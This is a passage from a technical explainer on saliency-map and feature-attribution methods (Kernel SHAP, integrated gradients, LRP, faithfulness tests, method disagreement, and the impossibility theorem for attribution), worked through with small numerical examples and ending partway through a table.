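The proof takes $v$ as given and does not specify what the score should be when parts are absent. Two people can therefore define that score differently, compute correct Shapley values for the same photograph, and get different maps.

Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if its weights follow a particular formula. For $M$ parts, a copy with $|z'|$ of them present gets the weight

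$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

This weight is infinite when all the parts or none are present, so the fit must match the model exactly in those two cases. The method is called Kernel SHAP. For the worked function, the constant must be 0 and the two weights must add up to 1, so the best fit to the remaining two copies is again (1/2, 1/2).

Exact Shapley values can be computed from the model's outputs alone, but this requires an output for every combination of parts. Sixteen superpixels have 65,536 combinations, and fifty have more than a quadrillion. In practice, software runs the model on a sample of the combinations, so the map is an estimate. Lundberg and Lee also describe faster methods for particular kinds of model, including one for deep networks that works backwards through the layers.

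### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also divide up the score, but they change all the parts together. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, follow a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and add up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

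With a black baseline, the photograph brightens from black to its normal appearance as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The scores have a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

In the worked function, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum of the inputs is $3\alpha$. The gradient for each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 1/3 and 0 after that, so each integral is 1/3. Multiplying by the changes in the inputs, 2 and 1, gives (2/3, 1/3), which adds up to the output's full rise of 1. $x_1$ gets twice the credit because it grows twice as fast while the output is still rising.

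With the baseline (1, 1), the result is (0, 0), because the output at the baseline is already 1 and there is no difference to divide. The two results are compatible, since one explains the output compared with no fur and the other compared with plenty of fur.

The method needs gradients, and therefore access to the model's internals. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the sum within 5% of its correct value. They recommend checking the sum and computing more gradients if the error is too large.

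Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). The smaller input, $x_1$, determines the output all along the line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients give it the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

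Their mathematical argument for the straight line was weaker than it first appeared. They claimed that integrated gradients are the only method of this type that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it supplies other sets of conditions that do single the method out. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), every path from the baseline to the input keeps completeness, though it may treat interchangeable inputs differently. Anyone who uses the method therefore chooses a path as well as a baseline.

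### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), starts from the target score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides the "relevance" it receives among the units that feed it, and the total is meant to stay the same from layer to layer. The basic rule, as *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* writes it, is

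$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ adds to the input of unit $j$, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. If a unit with relevance 1 receives 3 from one unit and −1 from another, the total is 2, so with a negligible $\varepsilon$ they get 1.5 and −0.5.

Other rules give different shares. *HiLRP* (2026), a version for vision transformers, uses a rule that increases every positive weight by a quarter. In the same example, the contributions become 3.75 and −1, and the shares about 1.36 and −0.36. The maps look cleaner, but they give more weight to evidence for the class.

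The basic rule gives (0, 0) for the worked function because the ReLU outputs zero at (2, 1) and so receives no relevance. The entire output of 1 comes from the constant in the formula. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, which explains why they fail where the score has levelled off. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's value with its value at the baseline. The ReLU falls from 1 at (0, 0) to 0 at (2, 1), and DeepLIFT's simplest rules credit this change to the inputs as (2/3, 1/3), the same result as integrated gradients.

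Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output. For inputs that are not negative, their example amounts to these two functions:

$$\max(0,\; x_1 - 1 - x_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max\big(0,\; \max(0,\, x_1 - 1) - x_2\big)$$

At (3, 1) both functions equal 1. If the basic LRP rule leaves out the constants, it gives (1.5, −0.5) for the function on the left and (2, −1) for the one on the right. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) give (1.5, −0.5) for both. The difference counts against LRP for someone interested only in the model's behaviour, who will want the same map for both networks. Someone who wants to know how a network arrives at its output may accept it.

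LRP takes a single backward pass, so it is among the methods that need the least computation, but it requires full access to the network and a rule for every type of layer. The older rules do not work for some operations in transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that attention and layer normalisation (a step that rescales each token's numbers) stop the total relevance from staying constant. It restores the constant total by treating the attention weights and the rescaling factor as fixed during the backward pass. The map then leaves out any effect a token has by changing where other tokens attend. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that a later method, AttnLRP, avoids this omission by dividing relevance between the attention weights and the values they multiply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues that writing a new rule for every new type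 of layer is unsustainable, and instead defines rules for the elementary operations that make up the layers.

The results for the worked function are all correct, but for different questions:

| Method | Result at (2, 1) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | Does a slight change to this input change the output? |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | Does the output fall if only this input is absent? |
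| RISE | (1, 1) | What is the average output when this input is present? |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | How much does this input add on average, over all orders of arrival? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | How much of the rise comes from this input if both grow in proportion? |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | (0, 0) | The same, for the rise since (1, 1) |
| LRP, basic rule | (0, 0) | How much of the output do the layers pass back to this input? |

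### What counts as absent

In the worked function, 0 can plausibly stand for "absent". A photograph has no such value, because every pixel must have some colour. Integrated gradients usually uses black, but black pixels then always score zero, as they do with gradient times input. Grey can be just as arbitrary. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues describe greying out the absent superpixels, whereas Lundberg and Lee describe filling them with an average of the neighbouring pixels.

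Tabular data has the same problem. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a baseline of all zeros can produce counterintuitive results, because zero often has an arbitrary meaning. A person's height, for example, is never zero. If the baseline is the average person instead, someone of average height gets a score of zero for height, which makes sense if the question is how this person differs from others.

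Altered inputs can also contain evidence that was not in the original. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. Blurring leaves fewer sharp edges, but they found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the score hardly drops. They therefore used a blurred background when adding pixels back and a constant colour when removing them.

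Resampling replaces the missing part with values from other examples. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to do it: draw the values at random, draw values that fit the rest of the input, or follow a causal model of how the data arise. Random values can produce combinations that never occur, such as a dog's ear on a cat. Values that fit the rest of the input avoid this, but they may give the cat another cat's ear, and the model's score for "cat" will then stay high even though the original ear was important.

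SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, uses values that fit the context. Its $v(S)$ is the model's expected score given the known parts, although to simplify the calculation they often assume that the parts are independent. Without this assumption, calculating $v(S)$ requires an estimate of how the parts vary together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is typically unknown, and its title names one current approach, large pretrained models for tables. Lundberg and Lee's definition can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes a weighted sum in which one feature has a weight of zero but gets as much credit as another feature it is correlated with. That is reasonable if the question is which features carry information about the output, but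 misleading if it is which features the model uses.

All these substitutes can take the model outside its training data. A classifier that has never seen a half-grey cat may give it a low score because the picture is strange, even if the hidden half was unimportant. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about Shapley values, which mix pieces of the input with pieces of the baseline. Their own method has the same problem, since few training photographs look like a cat at 5% brightness. A removal score therefore combines the importance of a part with the model's response to the substitute, and the two can't be separated from the score alone.

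Words are even harder to remove, because deleting one changes the grammar and shifts every later word. Sundararajan and colleagues instead replace the numbers that represent a word with zeros. They admit that this is not a valid input, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. Others use a padding token, which normally fills unused space, or a mask token.

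### Generated text and vision-language models

A language model produces its answer token by token, so each token of the answer can have its own map. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a translation model that turned "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. The score for "Morgen" came mostly from "morning", and the score for "und" mostly from "and". Petsiuk and colleagues made maps for single words of an image caption, such as "horse" and "carriage". Their method works for any continuation of the sentence, so they also made a map for "white", a word they chose themselves.

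The map for a later token raises a problem that classifiers don't have, because earlier output has become part of the input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit and the earlier French words stay fixed, most goes to "black". A third map explains the whole French sentence in terms of the prompt. All three maps use the same model, sentence and method (integrated gradients).

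Nguyen measured the effect on 120 questions from a public dataset. When all earlier tokens were eligible, the model's own output received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. When a summary contains an invented fact, the source document may have influenced the words the model wrote just before it. A developer looking for the cause may see most of the colour on those words and wrongly conclude that the document played no part. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy, and proposes labelling every map with the score it explains, the output concerned, the process that generated it, what stayed fixed and which tokens could receive credit.

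Completeness can also fail in current language models. Nguyen's test model was a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many subnetworks. As the input moves from the baseline to the real prompt, the routing can switch abruptly. Adding up gradients misses these jumps, so the attribution scores no longer add up to the change in the model's score. Holding the routing fixed made the gap much smaller, but the map then leaves out any influence the prompt has through the routing.

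Diffusion language models start from masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes a separate map for each step. Its baseline masks the prompt and keeps the tokens generated so far. A mask token probably represents missing text better here than in other models, because diffusion models learn from masked text.

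Computation time matters more for long answers. With 100 steps of integrated gradients per token, an answer of 500 tokens takes 50,000 gradient computations, whereas LRP takes 500 backward passes. A single map for the whole answer takes less computation, but it can't show which word of the prompt led to which word of the answer. Such a map can use the log-probability of the answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the answer as a whole, scoring each prompt token by how much more probable the answer becomes when the token's information is included.

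Several recent papers use AttnLRP or a similar method. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses it to find which parts of a prompt matter when a language model designs optimisation algorithms. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses its rules for models that take both images and text, and omits the constants on the grounds that they carry no information about the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) justifies its choice by efficiency, since one backward pass is enough.

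Attribution methods for vision-language models rank image patches and words together. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods rank the patches too low. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two of these methods ranked no image patch in their top ten tokens. Much of the ranking consisted of answer letters, punctuation and words from the question.

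Yuan and colleagues correct the balance with Shapley values for just two players, the image and the text. They replace all the image tokens with padding, then all the text tokens, then both, and measure each time how far the log-probability of the answer falls. If the drops are $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, the share of the image is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

Suppose the drops are 4 without the image, 6 without the text and 8 without either. The image's Shapley value is 3 and the text's is 5. VTRACE rescales the patch scores so that the totals for image and text have this ratio. In the example with the dogs, seven patches appear in the top ten after rescaling.

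Much of an image's influence also passes through the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In a photograph of an officer, the patch with the officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 when Yuan and colleagues counted only direct influence on the answer. It rose to 51st when they followed the strongest path through the intermediate words, such as "wearing" and "badge", and to 2nd when they added up all the paths. VTRACE also did better than seven earlier methods in their tests on six sets of visual questions. However, those tests remove and restore tokens, so they use the same definition of influence as the rescaling step. This gives VTRACE an advantage when image and text are ranked together.

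## Faithfulness: whether the map describes the model

A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person would consider good evidence. A map can be plausible but unfaithful, as with the classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them. Suppose its map for "cow" outlines the animal and leaves the field dark. A person would also point to the cow, but the score came from the grass. A developer looking for this fault would wrongly conclude from the map that the model was sound. A faithful map would highlight the grass, and many viewers would take that for a failure of the method.

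Looking at a saliency map is not enough to tell whether it describes the model. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compare saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in an image. The detector uses no trained model, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, suggest that this misleads people because gradient methods tend to emphasise edges, which also stand out to the human eye. The maps therefore look sensible whether or not they reflect the model.

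Localisation tests, such as the one Cedro and Chlebus used, measure only plausibility, because they check how well a map picks out the object. For the cow classifier, the unfaithful map would score better. Researchers test faithfulness without a correct map for comparison by changing the model or the input and checking whether the map responds as it should.

### Randomising the model

If a map describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses that learning. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, working from the output layer down to the input, and drew a new map after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an image classifier of the mid-2010s. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them. Such a network can memorise the shuffled labels,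 and theirs matched more than 95% of them, but it does no better than guessing on new images. In both tests, they compared the maps with those of the properly trained network.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same in the parameter test, no matter how much of the network was randomized. In the label test, guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

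The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the maps' values. When it did, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps remained similar when compared by absolute value, and the map for a photograph of a junco (a small bird) still showed the bird's shape after several steps of randomization. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

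They trace the resemblance partly to the multiplication by the input. If the model is a weighted sum with random weights, gradient times input gives a noisy copy of the photograph. Convolution can also produce edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a tiny network that passes one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is

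$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. In an evenly coloured area, all nine ReLUs around a pixel are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient there differs from its surroundings even if the weights are random.

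Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A random network may respond to it simply because it is there, while a trained network responds to it because the digit determines the label. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the model. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label.

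Guided backpropagation passed the test in these tasks. Its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both photographs. The method's maps therefore do depend on the model, although the earlier results seemed to suggest otherwise. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is a set of example maps from artificial tasks, so the original finding still holds for ordinary photographs.

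Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a problem with the comparison itself. A common measure of similarity between images, SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would have a covariance near zero. Its maps would therefore appear to change completely when the model changes, and it would pass with one of the best possible scores. Gradient maps of ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good results may partly reflect this.

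Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should survive some of the randomisation. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so its score in the map should stay near zero. They kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised everything from layer 12 upwards, with five different sets of random numbers. The LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still left out the surface of a lake. They also tested ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When they randomised a single layer, the network's class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

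Binder belongs to the group that introduced LRP, which does better under this argument than under the randomisation test. The argument also no longer applies once randomisation reaches the first layer, because no trained layers are left. Guided backpropagation maps had not changed even then. The test is therefore reasonable evidence against using a method on ordinary photographs if its maps of them never change, but poor evidence for ranking methods whose maps do change.

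All these results come from convolutional networks now mainly of historical interest. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the parameter test on HiT, a variant of the vision transformer designed to make the role of each patch interpretable. The maps changed greatly when the parameters were randomized, although one of the two similarity measures showed more resemblance to the original maps than the other. Because HiT is built to be interpretable, we can't infer from its success whether Grad-CAM, for example, would pass on a standard transformer.

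### Small changes to the input

A faithful map should also stay the same when nothing that matters to the model has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks therefore had identical outputs and gradients.

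A unit with a single input pixel illustrates the effect on a map. If the pixel is 0.9 and its weight is 2, the unit receives 1.8. After the shift, the pixel is −0.1 and the added constant is 2, so the unit still receives 1.8. But gradient times input, which here is the weight times the pixel value, changes from 1.8 to −0.2.

Gradients and guided backpropagation each gave the same map for both networks, while gradient times input and LRP gave different maps. Integrated gradients gave different maps with a baseline of zero, but not with a black image as the baseline. The black baseline also failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image instead of a constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the map.

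This is partly the baseline problem again. Zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different baselines. Both maps can be correct, but a reader who doesn't know how the developer encoded the pixels can't tell that the baselines differ. Guided backpropagation passes this test and fails the parameter test, so neither test can replace the other.

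Other researchers kept the network as it was and altered the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, 2017) showed that two similar images with the same predicted class can have very different maps. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, 2019) chose in advance what the map should show. They changed an image in ways that a person can hardly see and that kept the network's output almost constant, and produced a map that contained the words "this explanation was manipulated". Someone who controls the input can therefore also control the explanation, which matters if an auditor relies on it.

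These experiments do not show that the maps are unfaithful. If the gradient differs at the altered image, an accurate gradient map must differ too. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network itself, and say that their results don't make maps meaningless. The results do show that a map may hold for one image and not for another that looks the same, so a user can't safely generalise from it.

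Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trace part of the problem to training. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, they show that for a one-layer model, the gradient map can change only as fast as the slope of the score changes. They also tested adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small input changes designed to mislead it. On three image collections, this concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier when the image contained random noise. However, the maps became less steady by another measure, because they could change a lot while the output hardly changed. Blurring the feature maps inside the network during training restored some of that stability.

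The methods that improved stability greatly reduced accuracy. On ImageNette, a small collection of photographs, the ordinary network classified 96.3% of images correctly, the adversarially trained network 70.8%, and the one with blurring 66.6%. In a separate study, 65 participants found the smoothed maps more trustworthy, but such ratings measure plausibility. The networks were again convolutional.

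### Removing the highlighted parts

Deletion and insertion scores check a map against the model's own outputs. For deletion, a program hides the pixels from highest attribution score to lowest and records the target score after each step. The faster the score falls, the better the map. Suppose a photograph has four regions and the target score starts at 0.9. Hiding the regions in the order given by one map lowers the score to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the five readings average 0.28. The order from another map gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, an average of 0.54, so the first map does better. For insertion, the program starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. The faster the target score rises, the better the map.

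Deletion can identify the faithful map for the cow classifier, because the score collapses when the program hides the grass but stays high when it hides the cow. But this assumes that the score falls because information is missing, not because a half-hidden photograph is unlike the training images. Binder and colleagues filled the hidden regions with pieces of a blurred copy, which keeps the image closer to a normal photograph, though it still isn't one. In their version of the test, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients, almost the reverse of the order in the randomisation test.

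The scores also define influence by removal, so they favour methods that use the same definition. The recent tests of VTRACE on vision-language models have this weakness, so they don't show that VTRACE is better at measuring influence defined in other ways.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2018) use retraining to deal with the strange images that removing pixels creates. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each method and each fraction removed. A large drop in accuracy indicates that the method found informative pixels. On artificial data with known informative features, a ranking that put those features last caused no drop until 75% of the features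 had been removed and removal reached the informative ones.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applies the test to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Networks trained and tested without the 70% of pixels that integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest were about as accurate as networks trained on whole images. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest did reduce accuracy. Taken at face value, this means that integrated gradients are a poor guide to which pixels matter.

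The remove-and-retrain test can mislead because it measures newly trained networks. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result therefore reflects which features are informative in the dataset more than the particular model's behaviour. If a model identifies cows by the grass around them, a faithful map will highlight the grass. But a network retrained without the grass may learn to recognise the cow itself, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every one of a set of redundant features is gone.

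Smooth maps may also have an unfair advantage. When the researchers behind the CIFAR-10 comparison smoothed their own method's maps, it did about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias connected with blurriness in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. Bhusal and colleagues use ROAD to argue that their smoothing does not make maps less faithful, so their conclusion needs support from a different kind of test.

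### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always apply more than one explanation method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mainly compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the scores themselves could not be compared across methods.

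Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common:

$$\frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

Here $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features. If two methods share three of their top five features, feature agreement is 0.6. Rank agreement is stricter because it counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists. If only one of the three does, rank agreement is 0.2.

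Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tabular data, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when both scored superpixels. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because they used enough samples for the results to settle, or many more than earlier work recommends. The models they tested, such as ResNet-18, are older types.

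In their view, different methods may give different false explanations of a complex model. One cannot conclude this from the figures alone, since several methods gave different but correct results for the worked function in the previous section. One pattern supports the more charitable reading, that the methods disagree because they measure different things. On data about criminal defendants, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two estimate contributions, so one would expect the pairs to differ.

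Even if every map is correct, a user still has to choose one. Krishna and colleagues ran an online study in which they showed researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may make a model easier to work with, but it changes the model and does not show which method described the original correctly.

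A related conflict arises when a developer retrains a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers collinear features, which carry nearly the same information. Equally accurate models may rely on different ones, in which case no single ranking of the features is faithful to all the models. A method can avoid this conflict only by not ranking such features against each other. Neighbouring pixels usually carry similar information, so the problem probably affects photographs too.

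### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a person can infer from a map that is correct by its own definition. They consider questions about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether slightly increasing a feature's value would raise or lower the target score, and whether the feature affects the model's output at all. Their theorem rests on four premises.

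- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model merely adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. A black image usually meets this condition.
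- The model comes from a class that is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the input and quite differently further away. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two premises. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not, so the theorem does not cover them.

From these premises, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model in the class has both. In a simple example with one feature, the feature's value is 1 and its baseline is 0. Model A outputs $x$ everywhere. Model B outputs $2x$ up to $x = 0.75$ and $3 - 2x$ after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 1. Yet a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's, so the score does not show which way the output will change.

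The theorem states the consequence for any rule that a reader might use to turn attribution scores into a yes-or-no answer:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose a reader uses a saliency map to judge whether the model reacts to a certain pixel. Sensitivity is the probability that the reader says yes when the model does react, and specificity is the probability that the reader says no when it does not, each taken for the model where it is lowest. If one is 90%, the other can be at most 10%. A reader who ignored the map and said yes at random 90% of the time would do equally well.

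A positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature, though both inferences are common. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimate of patient survival.

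Because the worst-case model may never occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could identify which features the network reacted to, and in which direction, when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images they did no better than SHAP and integrated gradients.

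The image result covers only single-pixel features in small convolutional networks trained on digits, clothing and tiny photographs. People read regions of a map, so it would be more relevant to know whether the highlighted regions are the ones the model reacts to. But the theorem also applies to groups of features, so using larger regions may not avoid the limits it establishes.

The theorem leaves several things possible. Any of these methods gives the right answer for a model that is a plain weighted sum, and stronger assumptions about a trained model might rescue the inferences for others. The gradient reliably shows whether the model reacts to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, a developer can skip the map and query the model directly, by changing the feature and reading the output. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, then $n$ random queries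 detect a reaction with probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the range of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest reaction of interest. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries find a reaction to a single pixel at least 92% of the time. The number grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may interact. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a watermark of ten pixels needs about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. Querying is therefore practical only for someone who already has a specific suspicion.

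### Interpretable models or post-hoc explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should design interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She says that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm, and she discusses where interpretable models could replace them in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. Part of her case is that a post-hoc explanation can never be fully faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every respect would amount to the model itself and make the original unnecessary.

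This argument applies most directly to surrogate models such as LIME's weighted sum, which imitate the original model and therefore get some cases wrong. It applies less clearly to gradient maps, which can be exact but very incomplete descriptions of the model. The larger problem with gradient maps is that people want to draw conclusions that go beyond what the maps show.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) concedes that post-hoc explanations are approximations but still defends their use in science. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. A biologist who uses a network to study a disease may not need an exact account of the network's computations, because an approximate one can be enough to suggest a hypothesis to test by experiment. Oh adds that scientists have always learned from deliberate simplifications, and that a procedure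 with a good record can justify a belief even if nobody can follow every step.

Oh's defence assumes that the model approximates the phenomenon well, that researchers have access to the model, and that they have properly validated the explanation method for the task. It does not cover generative models. The cow classifier would violate the first condition, since a zoologist would learn something false about cows even from a perfectly faithful map of it.

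Rudin and Oh also consider different situations. Oh's scientist can discard a misleading explanation when the experiment fails. Rudin's judge or doctor has to decide on bail or treatment in a single case, usually without an experiment that could expose the mistake, and Oh's argument gives them little reason to rely on a map.

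## What a map leaves its reader to work out

A saliency map can describe its model correctly and still explain little. According to a common objection, it shows where the evidence lies in the picture but not what the evidence is. The argument has four steps:

1. A map gives each part of the input one number for one output.
2. Models that compute different things can produce the same map.
3. A reader who wants to know why the model gave its output must therefore supply the reason.
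4. Supplying the right reason takes knowledge of the method, the model and the subject matter.

Only studies of experts and laypeople can settle the claim about knowledge. Examples are enough to test the rest.

By definition, a saliency map gives one number for each part of the input, but how much a reader can learn from that number depends on the part. When a map highlights the word "worthless" in a customer's complaint, the highlight needs little interpretation because the word has a meaning of its own. When it highlights a patch of fur, a single number can't show whether the colour, texture or shape mattered.

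### Different reasons for the same map

Two invented models show how this happens. Both look at a strip of four pixels, where white is 1 and black is 0. One responds to brightness and the other to stripes:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4), \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4)$$

The strip to explain is white, black, white, black.

| | Brightness model | Stripe model |
|---|---|---|
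| Output for the strip | 1 | 1 |
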